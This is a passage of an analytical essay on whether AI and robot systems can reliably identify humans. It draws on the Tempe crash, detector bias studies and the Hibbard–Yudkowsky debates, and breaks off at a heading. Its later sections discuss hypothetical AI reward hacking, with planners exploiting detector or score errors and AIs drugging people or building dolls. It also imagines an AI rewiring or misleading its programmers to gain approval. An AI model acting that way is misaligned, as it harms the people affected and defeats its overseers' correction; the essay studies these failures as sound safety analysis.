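The obvious reply is that a model can have some features that ignore the body and others that identify it. There is even a reason for imitation training to produce both. Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies*, worked it out for robots that learn from a few real recordings and many simulated ones. In simplified form, the weight that the trained model gives to the real recordings is

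w p_real / (w p_real + (1 − w) p_sim)

where w is the share of training devoted to real recordings. The values p_real and p_sim measure how closely the real and simulated examples match the current situation, as the model represents it.

Suppose w is 0.1. If the model represents real and simulated situations identically, p_real and p_sim are equal and the weight is 0.1, so the robot mostly repeats movements that worked in simulation. If the model represents them as completely different, p_sim is zero and the weight is 1, so the robot learns nothing from the simulation. If p_sim is 1/81 of p_real, the weight is 0.9, and the robot learns from the simulation while relying mainly on real experience. The best features let the robot share knowledge between real and simulated situations while still distinguishing them enough to show which movements apply.

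Their experiments fit this account. In two-dimensional plots, real and simulated features often seemed to merge, but a small network could tell them apart with about 100% accuracy. The method that worked best attached an explicit label for the environment and trained the remaining features to ignore it. On three real tasks, with the best mix of data for each, this method succeeded in an average of 21 of 30 trials, compared with 15.3 for plain mixing and 14.3 for training the features to ignore the environment without adding a label. Lei and colleagues saw similar trends when they combined human and robot data, but did not study that case in detail.

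*ACE-Ego-0* (2026) applies a similar idea to people. The part of the model that produces movements receives a description of each robot's body. For human videos, which have no such description, it receives a learned code for the collection the video came from.

This reply answers the claim that imitation must make identification worse. It doesn't provide the concept of a human that a goal about humans needs, because the features in these experiments distinguish sources of data. The codes in ACE-Ego-0 also reflect the camera's position, the look of each collection and the quality of its annotations. Engineers supply these codes, so the model doesn't have to recognise a person to receive the right one. The small network in Cai and colleagues' test had access to the body's pose as well as the images, and may have used differences unrelated to looking human.

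More importantly, these features concern the body doing the task, which in recordings from head-mounted cameras is the wearer's. A goal of keeping humans safe is about the people around the robot, but a feature for the robot's own body would stay the same however many people walked past, because that body doesn't change.

A vision-language-action model may well represent people too, since it starts from a vision-language model that has already learned about them from photographs. But experiments with OpenVLA showed that robot training can erode such knowledge. Researchers could test whether scale helps by placing bystanders, mannequins and other robots in the background and checking, at each level of pretraining, whether a readout can distinguish them.

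Even a good feature for bystanders would protect them only if it affected what the robot does. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) investigates the gap between representation and action in π0.5 and another robot model, GR00T N1.7. The researchers change the instruction but not the scene, for example from picking up the ketchup to picking up the milk, and use probes to check whether the model's internal representation of the instruction identifies the new target. As the title indicates, a robot model can contain information that does not control its movements.

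### Whether separately trained models converge

The third view also predicts that separately trained models will arrive at similar concepts. If they do, engineers could expect the concept "human" to carry over when one model replaces another. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as models become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when one learns from images and another from text.

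Researchers test the hypothesis by giving two models matching inputs, such as a photograph and its caption, and comparing their representations. A global measure such as centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the whole pattern of similarities among the items. A local measure counts how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours in one model are also among its ten nearest in the other.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that size alone can raise these scores. Wider models look more alike by chance on global measures. Deeper models have more layers to compare, and researchers usually report the best match. To correct for both, the team shuffled the items so that photographs no longer matched their captions, and recomputed the score 200 times. If τ is roughly the score that only 5% of the shuffles exceed, the calibrated score is

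max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ))

where s is the original score. An original score of 0.30 shrinks to 0.07 if τ is 0.25.

They applied this calibration to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using 1,024 images with text. It reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. More capable language models matched the vision models more closely on which items are near each other, but not on the distances between them.

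In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) replied in October that the correction itself can remove the global trend when applied to the best match over many layers. They consider global convergence an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the global and local measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast between them is hard to interpret.

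Agreement about neighbours might be enough for a person readout. Engineers could store labelled photographs, run them through each new model, and report a person whenever most of the ten photographs nearest to a new image show people. The neighbours wouldn't have to be the same photographs in each model. But if every model places mannequins close to people, every version of the readout will mistake mannequins for people.

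Others doubt that the similarity between models comes from the world they describe. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. Models with random weights had a CKA similarity score of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained models. Width can inflate CKA, so part of the untrained models' score may be an artefact. The paper attributes the similarity that remains after training to shared architecture and shared statistics of the data. It also finds that models are more similar in how they process their input than in how they use it to reach a decision. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but reports no consensus on what the models are converging towards.

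There is less evidence about systems that act. *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations* (2026) describes an agent that learned to follow instructions in a simple simulated world. Its representations matched those of several language models at 0.70 to 0.73 on a retrieval measure with a maximum of 1, almost as well as the language models matched each other. That is a close match for systems trained so differently, but the agent's world contained no people. According to *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026), researchers had largely left open whether world models that predict the effects of actions also converge.

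A high average score wouldn't show that models share a concept of a human. Gröger and colleagues' scores cover all 1,024 images together, so two models could represent buildings and landscapes similarly but distinguish people from statues differently. A better test would be whether models group pictures of people, statues, mannequins and humanoid robots in the same way.

Even if models agreed completely, it would still be unclear what their shared representations mean. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) applies the disjunction problem, a long-standing puzzle in philosophy, to the hypothesis. Suppose an internal state occurs whenever a model processes a picture of a human or a mannequin. The state could represent "human" and sometimes occur by mistake, or it could represent "human or mannequin" and always be correct. Finding the same state in a second model doesn't show which interpretation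 is right. The paper recommends examining how a system uses its representations in a task. Even that might not give an answer for a robot that stops for both people and mannequins, because its behaviour is the same under both interpretations.

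## Whether failures in the field come from thin data or wrong categories

When a detector misses somebody, engineers usually collect more images of similar people and retrain it. This works if the detector had too few examples, but not if its categories don't fit what it encounters. To tell these cases apart, we can ask whether retraining on unlimited labelled examples would fix the failure if the labels, and what the rest of the system infers from them, stayed the same. If so, the data were too thin, which supports the view that ordinary engineering is enough. If someone would have to change the labels or the inferences, the failure is a small case of the ontology problem.

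Suppose a detector has to choose between "pedestrian" and "cyclist". If it misses people in yellow raincoats, more pictures of people in yellow raincoats will fix it. But if half the annotators label people pushing bicycles as pedestrians and the other half label them as cyclists, the detector will learn to give each label a probability of about 50%. Its estimate will typically be off by 5 percentage points after 100 examples and by half a point after 10,000, so more data brings the estimate closer to 50% without helping the detector choose.

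Failures can also come from the sensor. *AegisBench* (2026) describes an aerial search-and-rescue detector that found 2 of 759 people in night-time city scenes. "Person" was still the right category, so either the detector had learned too little about such scenes or the dark images contained too little information to find anyone. In the second case, engineers would need a better sensor.

### The Tempe crash

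On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first recorded pedestrian death involving a self-driving car. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last few seconds in detail from the car's data.

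The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. Uber's software classified each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its past positions and from a goal that depended on its class. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, the goal was normally to continue along that lane. "Other" objects had no goal, and the software treated them as stationary. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no goal either, but if the software kept classifying them as pedestrians, it could still use their speed to predict that they would cross. Whenever the software changed an object's class, it stopped using the object's past positions.

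| Seconds before impact | Classification of Herzberg | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
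| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Nearly every time it changed her class, it treated her as a new, stationary object. When it kept one class long enough to use her past positions, it also assumed the wrong goal and predicted that she would travel along the adjacent lane.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second in such cases, because the company worried about false alarms and relied on the operator to react. She was looking down until about a second before impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

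A correct prediction 2.6 seconds before impact would have given the car enough room to stop. Going by the recorded speeds, the car was then about 50 metres from the point of impact, and it could have stopped in about 42 metres without exceeding Uber's limits on automatic braking.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking to avoid interference between the two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 slightly different versions of the crossing, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. A working backup would probably have saved her even if nobody had fixed Uber's categories, which supports the first view.

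Thin data may explain part of the software's failure, but not all of it. With enough labelled pictures of people pushing bicycles, the software might have classified Herzberg as a pedestrian throughout and predicted the crossing from her speed. But Uber already had experience of people crossing away from crosswalks. Its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, operators told NTSB that they routinely met such pedestrians, and Uber trained the operators for this with moving dummies. More images would not have made the software assign those pedestrians the goal of crossing, or stopped it from discarding their past positions.

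When the class changed from "vehicle" to "bicycle", everything the software had recorded about the object's movement was still true, but it discarded the earlier positions instead of rebinding them to the new class. In effect, the software treated something as the same object only as long as its class stayed the same.

After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it kept an object's past positions when the object's class changed and could assign any pedestrian the goal of crossing. The company also removed the one-second delay and left Volvo's emergency braking on. In Uber's simulation, a version from September 2018 classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. That version also included six months of other development, so the simulation can't show which change mattered most.

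The engineers made the predictions depend less on getting the category right, so they didn't need a category for people pushing bicycles. This kind of fix is often more practical than adding a category. Waymo's low rate of pedestrian injuries suggests that developers can find enough of these fixes to make a car safe on familiar streets.

### Children and darker-skinned people

Most of the measured differences in detection accuracy between groups of people seem to come more from thin data or weak sensors than from wrong categories. For example, a detector's "person" category already includes children, so engineers can improve its performance on them without adding a label.

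The largest gap in the older studies is between children and adults. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested eight detectors on street images in which annotators had marked the children. On average, the detectors missed 43.9% of the children and 23.8% of the adults. PRNet, the weakest, missed 61% of children and 45% of adults, while Cascade R-CNN, the best at finding adults, missed 27% of children and 5% of adults. Better detectors found more people in both groups, but the ratio of the miss rate for children to the rate for adults rose from 1.4 to 5. This qualifies the argument that recognition problems shrink as systems improve, because the average can hide a group that benefits less.

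Only 591 of the 20,115 people with age labels were children. If training sets have a similar imbalance, more pictures of children should help. *LTV-YOLO* (2026), which presents a thermal-camera detector for young pedestrians, states that standard datasets still lack age labels and often fail to represent young people in varied conditions.

But Li and colleagues suspected that size was part of the explanation, because small boxes contain little information. *Descriptor: LYNRED Mobility Dataset Multimodal Detection Subset* (2026), another thermal dataset paper, reports that a car travelling at 100 km/h has to detect pedestrians from at least 50 metres away. At that distance, a child one metre tall would be 16.5 pixels high on one of the dataset's sensors and 23.3 on the other. Li and colleagues labelled only people at least 50 pixels high, so their figures don't cover anyone who appears that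 small. More labels can teach a detector to use those few pixels better, but capturing more pixels requires a sharper sensor.

The evidence on skin tone has changed. *Study: AVs May Not Detect Darker-Skinned Pedestrians as Often as Lighter Ones* (Streetsblog California, 2020) reported Georgia Tech research in which several technologies were between 4% and 10% less accurate for darker-skinned people. King's College London's announcement of Li and colleagues' work, *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker skinned pedestrians say scientists*, reported a gap of just over 7.5%. The revised paper no longer supports that figure. Its average miss rates are 30.2% for lighter-skinned people and 29.7% for darker-skinned people, and the difference is not statistically significant.

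Other systems may fail for different reasons. *WIDER-FAIR* (2026) reviews earlier work on face detection and finds that darker-skinned people tend to be at a disadvantage. It also cites classification studies in which the disadvantage remained however researchers balanced the datasets. If the same is true of detection, more data may not be enough, but a new category wouldn't help either. The cause could be the cameras or how the models learn.

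A newer and much larger study, *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025), looked at posture instead, running eight detectors on about 195,000 pedestrians from 31 European cities. The detectors were more likely to miss people seen from the side, people with straight elbows and people whose legs were parallel. Scarcity doesn't easily explain the elbow result, since about three quarters of the pedestrians had straight elbows. The side view is especially important because it is how a person crossing the road usually looks from an approaching car.

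### Wheelchair users

Wheelchairs raise both kinds of problem. *Addressing Disability and Ableist Bias in AVs*, from the disability rights organisation DREDF, describes a researcher who tested a driving model on images of a friend who pushes her wheelchair backwards with her feet. The model didn't recognise her as a person and indicated that the car should continue through the intersection, where it would have hit her. This is a single anecdote, but thin data plausibly explains it, since few training images would show anyone moving like that.

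In *PMMA*, Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) filmed volunteers with wheelchairs, walkers and canes in a Montréal car park and divided them into nine categories. They trained seven detectors on the footage and scored them by average precision, which falls when a detector misses people, draws boxes badly or chooses the wrong category. The best detector overall scored 72% for people in self-propelled wheelchairs, 44% for pedestrians without a mobility aid and 9% for cane users.

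Wheelchair users are therefore not inherently hard to detect. The very low score for cane users probably comes from confusion with other pedestrians, because a cane is thin. That confusion wouldn't matter for a robot that only has to stop for people. The volunteers were graduate students who didn't normally use these aids, and all the footage came from the same car park on one day, so the scores may overstate how well the detectors would work on real streets. Liu and colleagues added new examples and new categories at the same time. Training the same detectors with all nine labels merged into "person" would show how much the categories contributed.

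Some of the categories reflect decisions that someone has to make however much footage there is. When one volunteer pushed another in a wheelchair, annotators drew one box around the pair, another around the pusher and a third around the seated person. A system that counts people has to count these three boxes as two people. Someone pushing an empty wheelchair had a separate category, and a designer might similarly create one for a person pushing a bicycle.

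Researchers can also use incompatible categories. Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification*, wanted to distinguish manual from powered wheelchairs so that a driverless vehicle could prepare to take a passenger on board. They discarded 75 of the Montréal images because their annotators had labelled the chairs as powered, whereas the original dataset described them as self-propelled. Whether a category is wrong depends partly on what the system has to do. A vehicle that has to secure a wheelchair needs the distinction because powered chairs are usually larger and heavier, but a car that only has to avoid hitting people can treat both kinds alike.

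### Things that look like people

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how often person detectors mistake humanoid robots, including remotely operated ones, for people. There is also no standard error rate for mannequins or people on screens. The closest work addresses other questions, such as whether deepfake detectors are ready for robots with humanlike faces (*RoboFake*, 2026).

There is some reason to expect mistakes. *Human-Humanoid Collaboration and Ergonomic Risk* (2026) reports an attempt to locate standard human body landmarks in pictures of humanoid robots. Landmarks such as the top of the head, shoulder and elbow were generally easy to find or approximate on every robot. Those that depend on soft tissue or particular bones were missing, and only robots with humanlike faces had facial landmarks. Pose estimation relies mainly on the joints that people and robots share.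 But the researchers inspected the pictures by eye, so the study gives no error rate for any detector.

For most of today's look-alikes, more examples would probably be enough. Annotators can tell that a shop mannequin or a metal robot isn't a person, and engineers can add correctly labelled pictures of both, though they may not always want to. After the Tempe crash, Thatcham Research, a British research group, drove a standard Volvo of the same model towards a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. According to the NTSB, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly before hitting it. This test is useful only if the car's detector treats the dummy as a pedestrian, so teaching the detector to exclude dummies would make the test useless even though it would make the detector's category more accurate.

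A remotely operated humanoid is a harder case, because annotators could know everything about it and still disagree on the label. Until recently, almost anything that looked and moved like a person could be injured, had wishes and could give instructions. The humanoid has nobody inside to injure, but its words and gestures may come from a human. A system meant to prevent injuries should therefore exclude the humanoid's body, while one meant to follow human instructions should include what the operator says through it. The single label "person" can't serve both goals, so someone has to decide how to split it, which is the same kind of decision as whether to count chimpanzees as persons.

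Looking more closely at the robot may not reveal whether a human is operating it. In *AI or Human?* (2025), participants interacted with a robot and then judged whether a human or an AI was controlling it. They were right in 71 of 136 cases (52%), which is no better than chance, even though they had more information than a detector that sees only the robot's body. They mistook a human operator for an AI 50 times and made the opposite mistake 15 times.

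### Doing without a fixed list

Engineers can reply that the fixed list of classes is already disappearing. Modern systems can include a generic obstacle class, accept new categories described in words, or learn to drive without explicit classes.

A generic class ensures that an unfamiliar object still gets some response. Uber's software had a class called "other" for anything it couldn't identify, but this made matters worse because the engineers had decided that such objects were stationary and mattered only if they were directly in the car's path. A factory robot can stop when its safety scanner detects anything at all, but a car at 45 mph has to predict what will enter its path. The generic class becomes much more useful if the software tracks movement without knowing what is moving, as Uber's did after the crash. This is a good answer to the problem of wrong categories when the goal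 is to avoid collisions, but it doesn't help with a goal that applies only to humans.

Open-vocabulary detectors find objects that a user describes in words, so an engineer can ask for "a person pushing a bicycle" without building a new class into the detector. Robots can also learn categories from demonstrations. In *Show, Don't Tell* (2026), participants built unfamiliar objects from construction kits, then filmed themselves sorting the objects into trays and a basket. The system used the video to train a detector for those objects, and a robot then sorted them. These methods make it much easier to revise a list of categories. But a person still had to decide that the objects were worth distinguishing, and an engineer has to think of people pushing bicycles before asking for them.

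Broad training doesn't always provide the distinctions a task needs. Ahmed and colleagues trained networks fully on wheelchair images and compared them with a general vision-language model, whose features they left unchanged and fed into a simple readout. The best of these networks identified the type of wheelchair correctly 92% of the time, compared with 76% for the general model. The general model had probably encountered plenty of wheelchairs, but its features represented the differences between types less clearly.

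End-to-end driving goes furthest, because a single network learns to turn camera images into driving decisions. It has no list of classes, but it can learn the habits of the drivers it copies. Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin found that human drivers yield less to men, to people with darker skin and to people who look homeless. In the university's *Unyielding Bias*, the researcher Bhat warns that a driverless car trained on the same footage would copy this behaviour. The fault would lie in the drivers' recorded actions rather than in thin data or wrong categories, so more footage of the same drivers would only teach the network the same bias.

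Large general-purpose models can also treat groups differently without a fixed list. In *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave four language models 3,157 descriptions of a pedestrian about to cross. They repeated each description with added details about the person, such as age or disability, and asked whether the car should stop. Qwen-3 stopped about 70% of the time for a typical group, but only 10% for pedestrians described as paralysed. All four models stopped less often for this group, although Llama-3.1 still stopped 95% of the time.

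The text already stated that a pedestrian was there, so the models didn't fail to recognise a person. Some may have inferred that a paralysed person couldn't be about to walk into the road, which would be a mistake about movement, not a judgement about whose safety matters. Three of the four models were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and newer systems may do better. Still, the experiment shows that removing the class list doesn't remove the distinctions a model makes, and it can make them harder to find. The NTSB could trace the Tempe failure because Uber's software recorded each change of class, but an end-to-end network might not produce such a record.

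### Who notices that a category is wrong

In all these cases, people rather than the detector identified the failure. The NTSB and Uber's engineers reconstructed the Tempe crash after a death, although Uber's operators already knew that people crossed there. Academic researchers added the age labels that showed how often detectors missed children. An outside researcher tested the model on the friend who moves backwards. Ahmed and colleagues audited the Montréal images and found that the wheelchair labels conflicted.

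A system can detect some problems itself. Ahmed and colleagues had their best classifier set aside the images on which its confidence was lowest, and its accuracy was 98% on the remaining 70%, compared with 92% on all the images. A vehicle could request human help with the images set aside. However, the classifier's confidence only reflects the choice between a manual and a powered chair. It has no category for a device that is neither, and it may misclassify an unfamiliar mobility aid with high confidence.

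The warning was even clearer in Uber's software, which changed Herzberg's class repeatedly in about four seconds, though real objects don't turn from vehicles into bicycles. A simple program could have counted the changes, flagged that none of the classes fitted, and slowed the car. It could have done that without a better category, but it couldn't have worked out what the better category was. An AI that revises its own world model might be able to, but it would then have to decide whether the new category still counts as human for its goal. Uber's engineers could make the equivalent decision with the cars off the road.

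## Whether identification holds when the system optimises against it

Human detectors usually fail in situations that arise by chance, as Uber's software did in Tempe, and an accurate detector rarely fails this way. This changes when a planner uses the detector's score to choose what to do. The planner compares many possible futures and picks the one with the highest score, which may be the best one for people or one that the detector gets badly wrong.

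Suppose a detector scores scenes from 0 to 1 according to how clearly they contain healthy people, but in one scene in a million it makes a serious error and gives a random score in that range, whatever the scene contains. A robot that only reacts to its surroundings, and encounters 1,000 different scenes a day, will come across one such error about every three years. If a planner uses the same detector to compare a billion plans, each leading to a different scene, about 1,000 of the scores will be errors. If the best real outcome scores 0.95, the planner will choose a plan with an erroneous score unless all 1,000 of those scores are below 0.95. The chance of this is 0.95^1000, or about 5 × 10⁻²³.

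With a detector that makes a thousand times fewer errors, the planner would choose a mistaken plan in about 5% of its searches. Accuracy therefore helps, but the more plans the planner searches, the more accurate the detector has to be. If the planner can also calculate which small change to a plan would raise the score most, it can reach errors that random sampling would almost never find.

The type of error depends on the planner's goal. A planner that gains when happy people are present tends to find scenes where the detector reports people who aren't there. One that loses time whenever it detects somebody tends to find scenes where the detector misses people, such as a route behind tall racks where the camera can't see the people working. The packing robot that slows down for its operator has neither problem, because its speed rule doesn't choose between plans.

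### Hard-wired happiness

People were arguing about this long before robots had good person detectors. Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, wanted an alternative to Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics because he expected a super-intelligent machine to find loopholes in any law. In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), he proposed building simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire what these machines learned into more complex machines as their basic values. LeCun's design has much the same structure, in that a fixed module supplies the goal while the rest of the machine keeps learning.

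Hibbard warned that a machine built to maximise average happiness might learn to cause the deaths of unhappy people. He also thought it very dangerous to give a machine any values in its own interest, and LeCun's drives resembling pain and hunger would be such values.

Yudkowsky objected in May 2003 that a machine could satisfy Hibbard's goal with a euphoria-inducing drug, or with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". The design would appear to work until the machine had the physical ability to replace people. This is a serious problem for testing, since engineers can't observe how a weak system would use abilities it doesn't yet have.

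In an emailed reply, Hibbard compared the machine to a baby. A baby first loves its mother for simple things such as warmth, milk and smiles, but learns to connect these to a rich understanding of her. Hibbard said the sound of happiness in his wife's voice moved him, yet he would never think of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording. He argued that an intelligent machine would similarly come to associate human happiness with family, freedom and meaningful work.

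This is an early version of the view that learning supplies the concept, and Byrnes's account of crude detectors that train a richer predictor explains how that could work in people. But in Hibbard's 2001 design, the machine is still rewarded for expressions of happiness, even if it learns to distinguish them from happiness itself. A better understanding of people would help it predict what produces those expressions, including methods that have nothing to do with happiness.

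### Smiley faces

In a 2006 draft book chapter, Yudkowsky used Hibbard's proposal as an example of technical failure. He asked whether a superintelligence with Hibbard's recogniser would fill the galaxy with molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard answered on 5 June that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than a human, which would "certainly not be fooled" by such pictures. In his public *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he called the scenario contradictory because it assumed an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a smiley face from a human face.

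Hibbard also complained that Yudkowsky was criticising an old idea. In 2004, Hibbard had replaced the fixed recogniser with one that keeps learning. One set of processes would learn to recognise humans and their happiness, rewarded by agreement from the currently recognised humans. Another would learn how to act, rewarded by human happiness. He explained to another critic that the machine should keep relearning how people express happiness, because this may change as humans evolve.

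Yudkowsky replied on 6 June that the problem applied generally to supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples. "The AI *is* the code," he wrote, so it isn't separate from the code in the way people imagine when they expect a clever AI to look the code over and notice that it doesn't do what the programmers meant. While the AI was too weak to make molecular smiley faces, nobody would have corrected it for counting them as smiles. Once it could make them in enormous numbers, they would far outweigh the programmers' frowns.

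Yudkowsky made his most important argument six days later. He agreed that a superintelligence could easily tell a molecular smiley face from a smiling person. Even a simple program can compare the pixels of two pictures and find that they differ. But the pictures don't determine whether both count as examples of "smile". Suppose the training examples are three smiles, labelled positive, and some dogs, cats and boats, labelled negative. If the AI later meets three molecular smiley faces, there are eight ways to label them, all consistent with the training examples. The AI's choice depends on how it generalises.

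Yudkowsky's essay *Magical Categories* tells a story, which may not be true, about army researchers who trained a neural network to detect camouflaged tanks. The network correctly classified even the photographs they had held out from training, but it failed in the army's own tests. The photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and those without on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. More intelligence wouldn't have helped, since "cloudy" fitted the researchers' labels as well as "tank" did.

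The essay also applies the argument to humans. Terri Schiavo was an American woman with severe brain damage whose life support led to a moral and legal dispute. Yudkowsky pointed out that an AI couldn't learn from pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece whether switching off her life support was murder. Nobody in ancient Greece was on life support, so whoever labelled the pictures never had to consider the question.

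In his last reply, on 15 June, Hibbard argued that people agree on classifications well enough to understand each other. An AI rewarded for agreeing with them, he said, would learn the same classifications wherever they have a consensus, and people agree almost unanimously that a molecular smiley face isn't human. He accepted Yudkowsky's suggestion that "classify in the same way humans do" was better wording than "recognize as accurately as any human".

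### What each side established

Yudkowsky was right that a system's ability to distinguish two things doesn't determine which of them satisfies its goal. His scenario is also consistent, because in the 2001 proposal relatively simple machines learn to recognise happiness, and engineers freeze the result before building the more capable machine. That machine could therefore plan brilliantly while still using a crude recogniser.

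Real systems can also be highly capable and still make absurd errors. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, reports that even superhuman game-playing systems such as AlphaZero are highly vulnerable to adversarial attacks, in which an opponent searches for inputs that make the system fail. This undermines Hibbard's expectation that a highly capable system would automatically be hard to fool, although winning a game is very different from recognising people.

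But Yudkowsky didn't show that an AI would probably count the smiley faces. Eight possible labellings would be equally likely only if the AI generalised at random, and learning systems don't. If humans are a natural category, as Wentworth and Lorell's work suggests, a good learner may well distinguish living people from tiny pictures. Hibbard was also right that people broadly agree about ordinary cases, and that a system can learn this agreement. His argument is weakest where no consensus exists yet, and a planner with new technology could create many such cases.

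His later proposal for continual relearning has its own weakness, because those the machine currently recognises as human help decide whom it will recognise next. Suppose it recognises 100 people, then builds 150 talking dolls that it also counts as human. The dolls then provide 60% of the agreement that trains the recogniser. If they approve of counting dolls as people, relearning will reinforce the mistake. *Magical Categories* makes a similar objection, in which the AI mass-produces things that resemble programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms.

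A recogniser that keeps learning can improve, but the planner may be able to influence what it learns. A fixed recogniser avoids this problem, but nobody can correct its errors. Designers would need some source of correction that the planner can't affect, such as engineers who check the system while it is switched off.

In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), Hibbard eventually acknowledged a different flaw, that the AI would change people to make them easier to satisfy, and he called the dispute about smiley faces moot. This flaw doesn't depend on misidentifying anyone. Yudkowsky had made a related point that an AI with a perfect concept of a human smile could force people's faces into permanent smiles and then make copies of them. A system can therefore identify humans correctly and still treat them terribly if its goal rewards the wrong thing about them.

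Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) proposes a remedy in which the AI evaluates outcomes at one time from the perspective of humans at a different time. If it had to use the values people held before it acted, it would gain nothing by changing what they value. This would also exclude newly built dolls from the evaluation. Kosoy's PreDCA uses the same idea when it infers a user's wishes from what they did before the AI existed. But the AI would still need to identify the earlier humans, and their values might not cover situations that nobody had yet imagined.

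By then, Hibbard also distinguished sharply between self-driving cars and future AI. Engineers could specify how Google's car should respond to pedestrians and cyclists because they had designed most of its model of the world, which was much simpler than their own. He expected later systems to learn models too complex for people to understand, so people could not design such detailed safeguards for them. His view is close to the argument that robotics has only postponed the identification problem.

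### Checking with the programmers

The dispute continued in the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012), where Hibbard argued that a machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to learn human values. Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, mostly agreed but answered that "capability does not imply motivation."

In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore (2014) sided with Hibbard and suggested that an AI could contain code that compares its goals with what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had considered this too, but worried that an AI told to maximise the programmers' satisfaction with its code might rewire their brains. Loosemore found this odd, because an AI that is supposed to ask before it acts should ask before rewiring anyone.

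Whether the AI could get the programmers' approval by rewiring them depends on how the check works. If their approval is a quantity to maximise, the AI has a reason to obtain it by any means, including rewiring them. If the check is a separate step that blocks every plan until the programmers approve it, Loosemore is right that the AI can't rewire them first. But it could still present its plans misleadingly, and it would have to identify the programmers correctly.

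Loosemore also blamed the failures on an outdated picture of AI as a logical machine that treats its conclusions as certain. He preferred systems in which many weak constraints act together, as they do in human brains, so that no single mistaken goal would dominate. Today's neural networks are closer to this design than to logical machines, but adversarial attacks still work on them, so spreading a decision over many small parts doesn't by itself make it hard to exploit.

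### A frozen score inside a learning machine

Byrnes applied the argument to LeCun's proposal in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023). Because LeCun gave no formula for the social drives, Byrnes had to guess how engineers would build them. In his version, people watch early video from the robot's camera and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions:

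- Is the robot interacting with humans?
- Are nearby humans experiencing joy?
- Is the robot in the company of humans?
- Is a human praising it?
- Is a human in pain?

Engineers combine the ratings, with the last one counting against the total, and train a network to predict the result for any frame. They then freeze the network and put it in the intrinsic cost module.

Byrnes imagines an AI that straps people into beds and gives them drugs until they thank it continually. The scene could score the maximum for company, joy and praise, and zero for pain. He offers it as one of a nearly endless number of cases in which the score could be high and the result terrible, not as a prediction.

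For the design to work, learning has to generalise correctly twice. The frozen score has to be right about scenes unlike any that people rated, and the critic, which predicts future values of the score, has to be right about plans unlike any the AI has tried. If V is what the designers wanted, S the frozen score and Q the critic's prediction, the total error is

Q − V = (Q − S) + (S − V)

The planner chooses plans with a high Q, so it can exploit an error in either the score or the critic. In the earlier illustration, if each made a serious error on a different one-millionth of the plans, the search would encounter about 2,000 such plans instead of 1,000.

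Byrnes calls both problems adversarial, with the AI itself as the adversary. For example, an AI might find that films of happy people raise its score, start making its own, and discover an image texture that raises the score even further. People would see the AI as exploiting a fault in its own drive, while the AI would find the film very rewarding. Similarly, an AI that can invent new technology will consider plans unlike anything in its experience. If the critic wrongly rates one of them as wonderful, the AI will treat it as a brilliant idea.

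One response is to penalise unfamiliar plans. Byrnes thinks this has some promise, but the obvious versions would also stop the AI from learning and doing research. Another is to interpret the critic well enough to check directly what it values. This could address both errors, because people would compare Q with V, so S wouldn't need to be perfect.

### Replies to Byrnes

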